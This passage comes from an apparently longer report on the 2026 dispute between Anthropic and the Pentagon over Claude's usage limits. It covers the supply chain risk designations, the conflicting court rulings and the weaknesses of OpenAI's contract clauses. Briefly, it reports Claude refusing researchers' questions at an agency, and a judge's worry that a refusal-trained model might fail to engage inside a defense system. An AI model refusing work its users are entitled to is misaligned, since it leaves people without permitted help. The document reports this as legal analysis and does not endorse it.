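Michael suspected a different motive. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was leaking the talks to the press to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. The publicity did help Anthropic with consumers. But the two limits were in the Pentagon's terms before the quarrel, and Anthropic said the ban put hundreds of millions of dollars of business at risk. Michael's impartiality is also in question, since The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) noted reports that his financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, one of the companies that stood to gain.

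### The last offers

Emails released in the lawsuit show the positions hardening in early 2026. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable," rejected a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and offered Anthropic one more chance to agree on core principles. An anonymous official complained to reporters that the two limits had a large gray area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that surveillance may really be impossible to define in the age of AI, or that officials may have wanted the forbidden uses and preferred not to admit it.

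By mid-February the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by that Friday, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

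The Pentagon sent new wording overnight before Amodei's reply on 26 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Thezvi quotes one such clause from Michael, in which the department promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" let the department decide that no override was needed. A department can have honest reasons for leaving out an override, since an enemy might find a way to use it, but a promise on those terms would have been very hard to enforce.

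On the morning of the deadline, 27 February, Hegseth's team was ready to drop such phrases, according to an Atlantic report summarized in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reported that the two sides had probably settled the wording on autonomous weapons. The remaining dispute was about bulk data. Anthropic was now willing to let the Pentagon use Claude with material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return it wanted no analysis of large amounts of commercial and public data on Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to do that analysis.

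Amodei gave staff a similar account in the memo that dismissed OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that this phrase matched the scenario that worried the company most. These accounts of the final offer come from Anthropic's chief executive and unnamed sources, so they need some caution. But Michael publicly defended the use of commercial data, and the account explains why two sides so close on everything else failed to agree.

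At 3:47 that afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation soon after 5 p.m. The negotiators still kept exchanging drafts, and on the morning of 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal letter of designation that evening. In August the court ruled the designation unlawful.

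### Claude in the Iran war

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the strikes. It later reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for "target identification". This was consistent with Trump's order, because the six-month phase-out had just begun.

It probably did not breach Anthropic's weapons limit either. If Claude proposes targets and an officer approves them, a human still makes the decision. No published account of the limit specifies how long the officer must spend on each target or what they must check, so a commander could approve an AI system's suggestions quickly, with little scrutiny, and stay within the terms.

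Palantir was caught between its supplier and its customer. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in mid-March that the company was "still in the middle of all this", Mathews reported.

Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab on the first day of the war. That fits what Anthropic told the courts, which is that it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its lack of access was a good defense against the charge of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic could not have detected a breach of either limit by itself. Anthropic's remaining influence is that it could decline to supply the next version,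 since Claude Gov does not update like ordinary software and the Pentagon needs a newly trained model each time it wants a better one.

Anthropic could learn how the military had used Claude only by asking someone who knew. It asked after the Venezuela raid, and the Pentagon treated the question as an attempt to obtain secrets and later cited it as a reason for the ban. Telling a supplier about classified operations is a real security problem. But Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon had granted after 18 months of vetting, so cleared employees could in principle have reviewed the records without exposing them further. Thezvi reported that assurances about Anthropic's safety systems and embedded engineers were among the points under negotiation in February. The talks ended without an agreement on them.

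## The courts on whether the government may punish a seller's limits

On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. The judges upheld it partly because Anthropic can train Claude to refuse requests, so the ruling matters to any company that sells AI to the government and relies on technical safeguards.

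### The two designations

A supply chain risk designation is meant to stop a supplier from hiding something harmful in equipment the government buys. Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which Congress passed within the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). Anthropic was the first US company to be publicly designated under laws of this kind, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

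The two definitions of a supply chain risk are close, but a few words decided the cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
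| Who can use the law | The Pentagon, for national security systems | Any executive agency |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had openly refused to allow two uses of its product, so it would be odd to call it an adversary subverting a system. But the term "any person" includes a friendly supplier, and the word "manipulate" can describe ordinary engineering.

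Under FASCSA's own procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency head must normally get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers and give notice before acting. Hegseth invoked the exception for an urgent national security interest.

The announcements of 27 February had gone further than either law. Trump's order covered every agency, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under that rule, a cloud provider that hosted Claude for banks would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Just Security pointed out that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his authority under section 3252, and the government later conceded in court that he had no legal basis for the boycott.

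### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's boycott and Trump's order. The administration then removed the labels and took other steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

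On 27 August, Lin made her decision final by granting summary judgment, which a court can do without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the measures "illegal and baseless".

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same without them. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael's memo justifying the designation concluded that the risk had escalated partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

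The government argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin answered that Anthropic was taking part in a public debate about how the government should use AI. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without recording any supply chain concern. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

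The government has more latitude as a customer than when it regulates the public, so courts apply a more lenient test when it drops a contractor over something the contractor said. Lin thought this test did not apply because a ban across every agency and a boycott went well beyond ending a contract, though she found that the government would have failed it anyway. The Pentagon would have been in a much stronger position if it had simply let its agreement with Anthropic lapse.

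Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by publicly branding it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first disclosing its evidence or hearing a reply. A chance to reply mattered because the main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no such access. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear the company first.

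She then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Many suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. She wrote that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow required procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

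Lin also thought the security rationale was a pretext. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government later discussed how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also did not order the Pentagon to accept the two limits or to keep buying Claude. The Pentagon can choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

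### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, where a three-judge panel heard the other case. On 8 April the panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

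The judges disagreed openly at the hearing on 19 May. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas thought it made little difference whether the court looked at the current Claude or its successor, because AI would be totally different within three months. His view weakened one of Anthropic's best arguments, that it could not alter a model it had already delivered. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and that Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its challenge.

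On 25 September the panel upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. It reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress had hostile suppliers in mind. The majority disagreed, writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). It did not overrule Lin. It accepted that she had reasonably found no bad motive, and that the older law's reference to an adversary who might "subvert" a system pointed to hostile intent. But it held that FASCSA required no such intent.

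The evidence of an actual danger was weaker. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a military operation would violate its terms. The agency was evidently the CDC, which was not using the military's version of Claude. Lin's order does not record the claim about the operation, only that an executive asked about Claude's use.

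Katsas nonetheless saw a real danger that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". That seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the limits on military use were purely contractual. The two are easier to reconcile if Lin was describing models the Pentagon already had and Katsas was worried about future ones, since Anthropic trains every new version. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon could test each version before using it. Testing would probably catch a model that always refused a type of request, but might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

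The standard of review also helped the government. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it gave him extra deference because the subject was national security. It did not have to find that Claude would probably fail.

It rejected the free speech claim too, reasoning that the Pentagon removed Anthropic for refusing a contract term and had authority to exclude a supplier for that reason. The National Law Review reports that the majority pointed to Anthropic's years of public advocacy on AI safety, during which the Pentagon never retaliated and kept seeking the company's business. Lin had seen the continued negotiations as a sign that officials did not truly fear the company.

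The majority has good evidence on this point. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February demanded only that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it came before Amodei publicly rejected the terms. Lin's strongest evidence is Michael's memo, which lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk became unacceptable. She was also judging a much broader set of actions. A contract dispute can plausibly explain why one department removed a product, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why defense companies had to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

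On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon could act before hearing Anthropic's objections because it had a legitimate need for speed. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not have to review each system that used Claude.

In dissent, Henderson argued that the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. Contrary to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case, she argued that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

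On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also objected that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice procedure, that the ruling conflicted with the court's own due process precedents, and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

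The court had not announced a decision when Lawfare published Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which had put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

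### What exclusion has cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. The GSA removed Claude from its purchasing channels, and Mondaq reported that competitors moved quickly to take the business.

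The forecast of several billion dollars assumed that the boycott and the government-wide ban would stay in force, but the March injunction suspended both within a month. The D.C. Circuit's majority doubted that the designation had done unusual harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to the company's growth after March because her own injunction was protecting it by then. That growth doesn't show what the original measures would have done, but it suggests that Anthropic can withstand the narrower exclusion.

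The damage is now probably concentrated among defense contractors. The ban applies to products they use in performing a federal contract, which leaves hard cases, such as a contractor that runs its payroll on software containing Claude or shares one office system between military and commercial staff. The National Law Review expected some companies to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. The ban's scope is less clear because, by 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, a step Steptoe considers necessary for applying the exclusion broadly. Contractors have instead received letters asking them to certify that they do not use Claude.

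Reuters reported that FASCSA could also lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies after a review by several departments. So far civilian agencies have moved in the opposite direction, with the GSA reaching a deal with Anthropic in October.

A smaller supplier that earned most of its revenue from defense contractors might not survive the same treatment long enough to get a court ruling. Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

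### A working limit as a reason for exclusion

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon must obey a usage limit it has signed. Anthropic was challenging its exclusion and did not ask either court to enforce a contract. A company that finds the government breaking a signed ban on surveillance would still have to rely on the slow remedies for breach of contract.

The D.C. Circuit's decision affects the bargaining before anyone signs. A company might respond to weak legal remedies by building its limits into the model, so that Claude or a competitor refuses requests that exceed them. Under the majority's reasoning, that ability to refuse is part of what makes the supplier a risk. The government therefore has stronger grounds for excluding a company the more reliably its safeguards work, and less to fear from a limit that exists only in the contract, which cannot stop a weapon from working.

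The majority's best defense is that the government should not have to buy something that may fail it. If a missile defense system doesn't fire, the crew are in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon can buy from whomever it wants.

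But that principle mostly supports declining to buy Claude, or keeping it out of missile defense. FASCSA goes further by reaching into other companies' work, so a contractor can lose the use of Claude for drafting reports because the Pentagon fears what it might do inside a weapon. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. The D.C. Circuit answered that separating safe uses from dangerous ones would be slow and uncertain, a reasonable concern in wartime. But that reasoning still lets a company lose business over its limits in work where those limits could never put a soldier at risk.

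The reasoning also covers much more than AI safeguards. The National Law Review notes that a software provider could become a risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude every such company, since it would have few suppliers left. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, worries about the discretion this leaves officials, who can overlook an ordinary feature in one company's product and treat it as a security threat in another's. A supplier negotiating over limits cannot be sure which treatment it will get.

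Henderson's reading would protect a supplier that openly states what its model will not do, because stating limits openly is not deceptive. If the full court adopts that reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy the model, but it could not use FASCSA to exclude the model from its contractors' work merely because the supplier's limits are effective.

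## What OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War says

OpenAI announced its agreement for the military's classified networks on 27 February 2026, a few hours after Hegseth moved to shut Anthropic out. Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to a ban on domestic mass surveillance and to "human responsibility for the use of force". These sounded like the limits the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked how the same restrictions had suddenly become acceptable.

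OpenAI has not released its full agreement with the Department of War, but on 28 February it published two paragraphs. They restrict the Pentagon much less than the company's public promises suggest.

### From red lines to clauses

OpenAI lists three red lines in its post. It will not let its models carry out mass surveillance inside the United States, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

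The contract begins by giving the Pentagon broad permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that the use fits "applicable law", the military's operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon has to obey the law anyway, and it sets its own operational requirements. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), a post for the AI company Answer.AI, points out that no established protocols exist yet and that the military could probably write them itself.

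The limits come after this permission, and nearly all of them depend on rules outside the contract.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract language | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Existing rules, mainly the department's own |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No use to take over decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities" | The same rules |
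| No mass domestic surveillance | Handling of private information will comply with named laws and directives; no "unconstrained monitoring" | Existing rules, plus whatever "unconstrained" adds |

The weapons clause forbids a use only if another rule requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, found no statute aimed specifically at autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the US government has called the term flexible. The Pentagon could therefore conclude that a weapon that picks its own targets involves an appropriate level of human judgment, and approve it without breaching the clause.

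The next sentence of the contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing the directive without creating a new obligation. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that parties seldom put "must" in a contract just to describe an existing rule. If they are right, this is the firmest duty in the contract paragraph, but it is a duty to test such weapons, which implies that the military may build them.

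The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. A program that automatically revoked soldiers' security clearances would cross OpenAI's red line, but it would breach the clause only if an existing rule required a person to approve each decision.

On surveillance, the contract lists rules that already bind the Pentagon, including the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much foreign intelligence work. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* notes that all of these were in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The contract also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts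 the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it.

The contract bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The ban might add some protection beyond the listed laws, but the Pentagon can argue that any monitoring those laws allow is constrained by definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

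Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, concluded that the agreement's only real restriction beyond the law was department policy, which the department can rewrite. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said the language after "all lawful use" was "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Gao, though Carson co-founded a political group that campaigns for AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic.

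OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The published clauses don't support that claim on their own. Anthropic's terms barred two uses even where the law allowed them, but OpenAI's terms of 28 February contain no clear ban of that kind. The claim therefore depends on the technical controls and cleared staff that OpenAI also promised.

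### Whether the contract freezes the law

The clauses rely heavily on outside rules, so OpenAI's protection could weaken if the government relaxed those rules. OpenAI says in its post that this cannot happen because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which would require the military to follow today's standards even if the rules change.

Under OpenAI's interpretation, the contract would still require the military to test any autonomous weapon that used OpenAI's models, even if the Pentagon later dropped the testing requirement from Directive 3000.09. Its critics think the contract's requirement would end along with the directive's.

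A user on X asked whether the Pentagon interpreted "applicable law" as the law when the contract was signed or the law when someone acted under it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing. Her reply described OpenAI's intention, but the user had asked about the Pentagon's interpretation. A court would give little weight to an intention that only one side held and did not write down.

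Howard and Versweyveld argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. They first cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). In 1871 the railroad gave the Mottleys, a married couple, free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honoring theirs, and the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad. The agreement was valid when signed but became unenforceable once the law forbade it. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise escape future laws by signing contracts before Congress acted.

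Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, which ruined some of the banks. Their contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld say the Court took this to include future laws. They see little difference between that phrase and OpenAI's "consistent with applicable law".

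The sovereign acts doctrine also protects the government, as a party to a contract, from liability for the effects of general public measures it takes as a government. A federal appeals court has called the doctrine "inherent in every government contract". A company therefore can't use a contract to stop the government from taking such measures.

These cases show that a contract with OpenAI cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but the company doesn't need it to. In *Mottley*, the new law made it illegal to keep the promise, whereas OpenAI is worried about the law becoming more permissive. If Congress legalized a new form of surveillance, the Pentagon could still legally refrain from using OpenAI's models for it. The sovereign acts doctrine would also be a weak defense, because a looser rule would not prevent the Pentagon from keeping a stricter promise.

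*Winstar* also helps OpenAI more than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. Congress was free to change the accounting rules, but the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise to the banks. A company can therefore get a promise from the government that is still enforceable after the law changes, at least through a claim for money. OpenAI would need to show that its contract contains such a promise.

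On this question, Howard and Versweyveld have the better argument. Lawyers who want a contract to apply only the law in force at signing add a "freezing clause" that says so. These clauses, which appear mainly in international investment agreements, would be unnecessary if phrases like "applicable law" already had that effect. The published paragraphs contain no freezing clause, and the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in US government procurement.

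Other specialists who worked from the excerpts mostly agreed that the Pentagon's policies could change. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent such changes. Tillipman (2026) describes the contract's standard as "conditioned on existing legal authorities", which could fit either side's interpretation.

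### Changes by Congress and changes by the Pentagon

The weapons clause rests almost entirely on Pentagon policy, which is a weaker basis for a limit than a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives at any time but cannot change a statute. Executive Order 12333 falls in between, because the president can amend it without Congress.

OpenAI's legal argument is stronger for policy than for statutes, because no principle about the powers of Congress stops a department from promising a supplier that it will follow a particular version of its own rules. The parties could have written that the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would govern all use of the system, whatever later versions allowed. They did include the date, which is the best evidence for OpenAI's reading.

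But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable" directives. Even on a generous reading, OpenAI may have locked in the testing requirement but not the rule on human control.

Even if OpenAI's contract permanently fixed the rules as they stood in February 2026, it would not secure the company's red lines, because those rules allow the uses that Anthropic had tried to exclude. The 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the government already considered it lawful to buy and analyze Americans' data.

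### The backlash

The announcement went badly for OpenAI. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's stand only hours earlier. The press then reported that he and Emil Michael had started work on a deal on Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and had a rough framework within a day. Accounts differ on who called whom. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* says that Altman approached Michael, while Understanding AI says that Michael called Altman.

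In addition to the open letter and the user boycott, OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. EFF cited early reports that removals of the ChatGPT app had risen by nearly 300 percent, but without a base figure it is hard to know how many customers that represents.

Altman answered questions on X that Saturday night, then went back to Michael to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March he told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He admitted to poor timing and communication but did not concede that the original terms were weak. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, went further and said the original wording had left legitimate questions about surveillance unanswered.

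OpenAI published new contract language the same day. When Axios reported the change, the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. The Pentagon also planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers.

The pressure changed only the surveillance terms. OpenAI announced no change to the clauses on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, although the weapons clause has much the same weakness as the original surveillance clause.

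### The new surveillance wording, tested on one query

The first of the amendment's two sentences says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" means mainly citizens and permanent residents. The second sentence says the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

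Suppose an Army unit has a database of phone locations, bought from a commercial broker to follow militants abroad, that also covers many phones in the United States. Troops are about to deploy to an American city, and an analyst asks OpenAI's model to list every phone that was near a protest there last weekend and work out where each one is at night.

The purchase in this example is realistic. The US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1 percent of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has bought location data on phones in the United States without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but the DIA concluded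 in an internal memo that this did not apply to data on the open market. No independent court has ruled on the DIA's interpretation.

Mulligan seems to have misunderstood this area of law, or at least described it badly. When a user asked whether the Pentagon might analyze commercial data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called her answer false, citing a declassified intelligence report on purchases of commercial data. Senator Ron Wyden, who exposed several of the programs, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed Americans' data for years.

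The original February contract mentioned only "private information". The government could have argued that data for sale to anyone is not private, and the analyst's query would probably have gone through. Axios judged that the wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

The amendment improves the agreement by naming commercial data, but its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", has two possible meanings. It could affirm that a ban on domestic surveillance fits with the law. It could also mean that the ban extends only as far as the law does, in which case the Pentagon would argue that it bought the data lawfully and may search it. OpenAI's lawyers would have a good reply, because that interpretation would leave the second sentence, which specifically mentions commercial data, with almost no effect.

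**"Intentionally" and "deliberate".** The analyst means to find people at an American protest, so the Pentagon would struggle to call this query unintentional. But if the analyst instead asked for every phone that visited a militant compound in Syria and where those phones are now, the results might include a dozen in Ohio. The government usually calls this "incidental" collection, meaning that it expected to pick up some Americans while looking for foreigners. It has defended large surveillance programs on that basis for years, and the amendment leaves room for the same defense. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

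**"Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".** Next, the analyst looks up one of the Ohio phones and asks for its movements over the past year, a deliberate search for someone who is probably an American. According to Laperruque, however, the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring" either, and a government lawyer might argue that both require watching someone over time, which a single query does not do. In ordinary English, looking up a year of movements seems a lot like tracking, but Carson doubted that the Pentagon would count even building dossiers on private citizens from commercial data as surveillance.

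OpenAI's best answer is that the second sentence covers the "procurement or use" of commercial information, which suggests that the parties meant to restrict analysis as well as purchase. A judge could reasonably find that the protest query and the search for the Ohio phone both breach the contract, but would probably not find that the Syrian query does.

**"The Department understands".** The second sentence records how the Pentagon interprets the first and does not directly forbid anything. A flat prohibition would have been safer. Still, it would be awkward for the Pentagon to argue in court that the clause allows something its own stated understanding rules out.

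Officials have stretched words like these before. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's documents contradicted him three months later. The law behind the phone records program let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and officials persuaded a secret court that this covered records of every American's calls. OpenAI's amendment would face the same kind of interpretation, and nobody outside the Pentagon and OpenAI would normally see the query.

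### The replies

The Pentagon had already denied any plan for mass surveillance. An official told Axios that the amendment showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and that the department's business was warfighting. Michael also defended his refusal of Anthropic's wording, saying it would have stopped employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit soldiers. A broad ban on analyzing public data about Americans could block harmless work like this, though the parties could have listed exceptions.

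OpenAI's post says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any, and that the contract makes this explicit. But the two sides may mean different things by "mass domestic surveillance." If the Pentagon thinks that searching data it has bought is not surveillance, it can sincerely promise not to carry out mass surveillance and still run the analyst's query.

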